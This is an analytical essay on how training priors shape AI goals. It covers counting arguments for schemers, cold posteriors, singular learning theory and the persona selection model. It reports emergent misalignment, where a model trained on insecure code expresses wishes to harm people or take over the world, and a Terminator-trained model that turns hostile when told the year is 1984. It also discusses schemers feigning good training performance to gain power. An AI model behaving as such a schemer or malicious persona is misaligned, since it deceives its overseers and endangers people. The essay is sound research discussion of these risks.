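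Cooling only partly solved the problem. At T = 0.01, small convolutional networks did better on noisy CIFAR-10 images, but they improved only marginally across all the alterations, and their accuracy on unaltered images fell significantly. On MNIST, cooling helped with some kinds of noise but made predictions worse on brightened or striped digits.

The Bayesian average did better with a new prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training images barely vary. It then did about as well as an ensemble of separately trained networks, though it still did worse than a single network trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

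One experiment in the paper's appendix is more relevant to the question about goals. The training digits had a marker of ten extra pixels that perfectly indicated the class, so a network could fit the labels using either the digit or the marker. The test digits had no marker.

| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Single SGD network | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Ensemble of ten SGD networks | 88.7% | 73.0% |
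| HMC, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| HMC, new prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

The single convolutional network lost about half its accuracy, so it must have relied heavily on the marker. The Bayesian average did better than a single SGD network here, the reverse of the result on noisy images. The new prior did not help because it allows large weights wherever the training images vary a lot, as they do at the marker pixels. A prior that suits one kind of unfamiliar input can therefore be wrong for another. To predict behaviour in a new situation, one would need to know something about how it differs from training.

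### Counting the goals that fit the training data

Some writers on AI goals try to supply the missing prior by counting possible goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training might produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as a way to gain power later. A large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on what he calls the counting argument. According to this argument, a model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the current training episode, since performing well now would help it pursue that goal later. "More" schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

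Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility unless there is a reason training would avoid it. He admits this reasoning is not especially principled.

In Bayesian terms, both versions assume that schemers and other models fit the training data about equally well. They therefore depend only on the prior, not on how much each training example counts. The cold posterior effect could affect them only if it is evidence about the prior.

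Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that answer all 992 correctly has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get most other problems wrong, yet trained networks do generalize, even though they can also represent functions that don't. Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. These networks often lay close in weight space to networks that generalize well.

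This is a strong objection to treating all functions as equally likely. In Mingard and colleagues' small network, complex functions far outnumbered simple ones without being more probable in total. Counting possible goals could be just as misleading if the prior gives each complicated goal much less probability than each simple one.

The comparison with overfitting has a weakness, though, because overfitting shows up on new examples of the same kind as the training data, whereas a schemer would by definition do well on those. The convolutional networks that read the marker instead of the digit are a counterexample to Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize as people want. Those networks would have passed any test in which the marker was present, so good performance on held-out examples is weak evidence about which of two equally successful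 rules a network has learned.

Their deeper objection is to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then choose a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the method:

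| What the method chooses uniformly | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|
| The chord's two endpoints on the circle | 1/3 |
| The chord's distance from the centre, along a random radius | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint inside the circle | 1/4 |

"A random goal" is just as ambiguous until someone describes the process that selects it. A commenter on the post answers that the choice of process hardly matters, because friendly goals would be a tiny fraction under almost any process that did not build them in. The post's author replies that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the less the counting resembles training. The commenter also thinks that most of the work is finding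 out how training changes the starting distribution, so the two disagree less than their opening positions suggest.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that it is right to reason from a prior over goals. On their view, a goal is a convenient summary of patterns in behaviour, not a separate part that training could fill with different contents. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Even with a vast number of plans, they expect the system to find odd ones that exploit the classifier, such as cleaning the room forever without operating, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, which might also prevent lawsuits.

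They would therefore predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data. This is a sensible starting point, but they don't say which patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations. Predicting that requires a prior over untested behaviour, so their approach needs one too.

The simplicity argument for scheming at least provides a way to weight the possibilities. Since a schemer can have almost any goal, training could give it a very simple one, while a well-behaved model may need something more complicated. Carlsmith finds this less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because the benefits of simplicity, he writes, "seem to me quite small". Mingard and colleagues measured a prior that roughly halves with every extra bit of description. Under a prior that halves exactly, a description two bits shorter is favoured 4:1, and one ten bits shorter about 1,000:1. Small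 differences in simplicity can therefore matter, but only if bits of a goal's description correspond to bits in that prior.

Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, calling a goal simple just means calling it likely. They think the known biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. For instance, networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

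Neither side's argument predicted an experimental result in advance. The counting argument uses a prior with no justified weighting of the possibilities, and it assumes that training will follow that prior. The guess-and-check experiments suggest that it would be better to measure the share of parameter settings that produce each behaviour, but they used small classifiers, which have nothing resembling a long-term goal.

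### Using the learning coefficient to compare dispositions

Singular learning theory could replace a count of goals with a measurement. If two solutions have the same training loss, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower learning coefficient by odds of about

(n/T)^Δc

where Δc is the difference between the two coefficients. If Δc is 1, the odds after 1,000 examples are 1,000:1 at T = 1 and 10,000:1 at T = 0.1. Both the amount of data and the likelihood temperature matter here, although they made no difference to the truthful and approval-seeking assistants. In that example, every weight setting within a disposition fitted the data equally well. In a real network, small changes to the weights usually make the fit slightly worse, and additional evidence rules out more of the settings around the solution that needs greater precision.

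This matters for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, because researchers can estimate the coefficient from the training data alone, without waiting for the situation in which the two solutions differ. But they still have to identify the candidate solutions and work out what each would do in that situation. A low coefficient also doesn't mean that a solution is the intended one, or even that it is simple in the ordinary sense, as Lau and colleagues showed with their lookup table.

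The theory has the best record of advance predictions among these accounts, though only in small models. Chen and colleagues correctly predicted when the posterior of their toy model would switch from pentagons to hexagons, but SGD never made that switch. Carroll and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing a prediction about behaviour, because their transformer's two solutions, ridge regression and memorization, give different answers on functions absent from training. For some numbers of training functions, the transformer switched from ridge regression to memorization, as expected, but with the largest numbers it kept using ridge regression.

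The theory partly supplies a prior by measuring how much room each solution has in weight space. It explicitly includes the amount of evidence, but there is no established way to convert training steps into a number of examples. SGD failed to make some switches that the posterior predicts, so training does not always follow the posterior. For large language models, it is also unclear whether the estimates measure the learning coefficient at all.

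### Post-training as evidence about a character

The other accounts start from a network with random weights. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before its developers train it to be an assistant, and that earlier training may provide a more useful prior. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text, including the words and actions of many real and fictional people. Post-training, which turns it into an assistant, then mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

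A forum version of *the persona selection model* puts this in Bayesian terms. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over characters, and hence over hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is evidence that shifts weight toward hypotheses under which the Assistant would give the trained response and away from the others. The result is a posterior over Assistant characters, which the text of a conversation can shift further.

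Marks and colleagues use this to explain *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour has much broader effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. It then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that there were 38 US states.

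The insecure code is compatible with both an Assistant that sabotages code but is otherwise kind and helpful and one that is generally malicious. Which one the model learns therefore depends on the prior, as it did for the truthful and approval-seeking assistants. Human writing presumably contains many more generally malicious people than people who are malicious only when they write code. One commenter on *the persona selection model* suggests that training favours whichever source of text is both common and close to the model's current state, which would explain why models learn general malice more easily than malice limited to code.

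Another commenter objects that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model trained on it might have become careless without becoming malicious. One of the authors replies that the training examples look worse than ordinary carelessness. He estimates that about a sixth of them contain an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. The commenter answers that careless programmers do this too.

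A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this dispute is hard to settle. Suppose malicious programmers introduce such a vulnerability 50% of the time, careless ones 10% of the time and careful ones 0.1% of the time.

| Training evidence | Malicious | Careless | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10% | 89.9% |
| Five examples, each counted as a tenth | 1.2% | 52% | 47% |
| One example, counted in full | 4.4% | 88% | 8% |
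| Five examples, counted in full | 97% | 3% | Almost 0% |

The critic expects a careless model, not a malicious one, which fits the second and third rows but not the last. The prior and the programmers' habits are the same in every row, so the answer depends on how many examples are counted. The author also points out that broadly malicious behaviour is rare in the trained models, though more common than before. This result looks more like the middle rows, even though the training used far more than five examples. Perhaps careless and malicious programmers write such code about equally often, or training counts each example as much less than one full observation.

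A third commenter thinks the usual settings instead give each new document more weight than a pre-training document. Without an agreed count, the theory can predict which traits should become more common, but not by how much.

### Changing the prior or the evidence

Experiments that change one part of the supposed update are better evidence than explanations of a single result. In *inoculation prompting*, researchers train on the same insecure code but change the user's request so that it explicitly asks for it. Writing insecure code is then a sign of following instructions rather than of malice, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. The persona account explains this result well. It would be hard to explain from the trained responses alone, because they barely change.

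Tice and colleagues (2026) changed the prior by adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to a model's pre-training text, and the finished assistant behaved worse. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. This result is the closest the persona account comes to a successful advance prediction. One of the post's main recommendations is to add good role models to the training data, and one of its authors says the original draft was complete before Tice and colleagues' paper came out. But the recommendation was informal and didn't state an expected effect size, and Anthropic had already tried training on stories about such role models.

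Evidence from inside the models is also favourable. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who looked for patterns of internal activity that became stronger when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned broadly misaligned. The pattern that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening this pattern. This suggests that the training drew on a type of character the model already represented.

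The account explains most of the other evidence only after the fact. One of the authors says emergent misalignment helped convince him of the account, so it can't also be an independent test. The critic's request for surprising predictions made in advance is reasonable. The bird-name result is harder to explain away, as the critic concedes, because it is difficult to think of a large group of modern writers who use archaic bird names.

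Marks and colleagues also doubt that post-training is exactly a Bayesian update. If it were, the post-trained model would still only predict text, but with revised beliefs about the Assistant. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a message in which a user offers to flip a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one it tends to avoid. The model had to continue the user's message rather than answer as the Assistant. In one version of the test, it gave a probability of 88% to the coin result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The model before post-training typically gave each about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. One possible explanation is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes.

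Even a perfect Bayesian update would not determine some of a model's dispositions. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both would produce the same answers in training, but an Alice who lies might go on to lie about other things, whereas Bob is telling the truth when he says he knows nothing about the 2024 Olympics.

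The same ability to switch characters weakens one of Belrose and Pope's arguments against scheming. Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer like the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like the evil Terminator from that film. A small change in the input produced a large change in behaviour, which we would not expect from a general preference for smooth functions. The experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce a schemer, since the researchers chose the training data to test this kind of generalization.

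The persona account comes closest to supplying a usable prior, because researchers can read and alter the text that shapes that prior. It does not specify how heavily to count the evidence, and its authors think it is somewhat too strong to say that training follows the posterior. They also expect that much longer post-training could create behaviour that comes from no character in the original text, although they did not notice the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

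One commenter proposes an experiment that could measure both the prior and the count. Before post-training, researchers would give a model documents about two invented assistants who both like going to the beach. John also likes football and Renaissance art, while Sam likes basketball and Dutch painting. The researchers would then train the model only to like the beach, and see whether it also came to like football or basketball. By varying the number of documents about each character, they could find how much text it takes to change the odds, and they could record their prediction before training.
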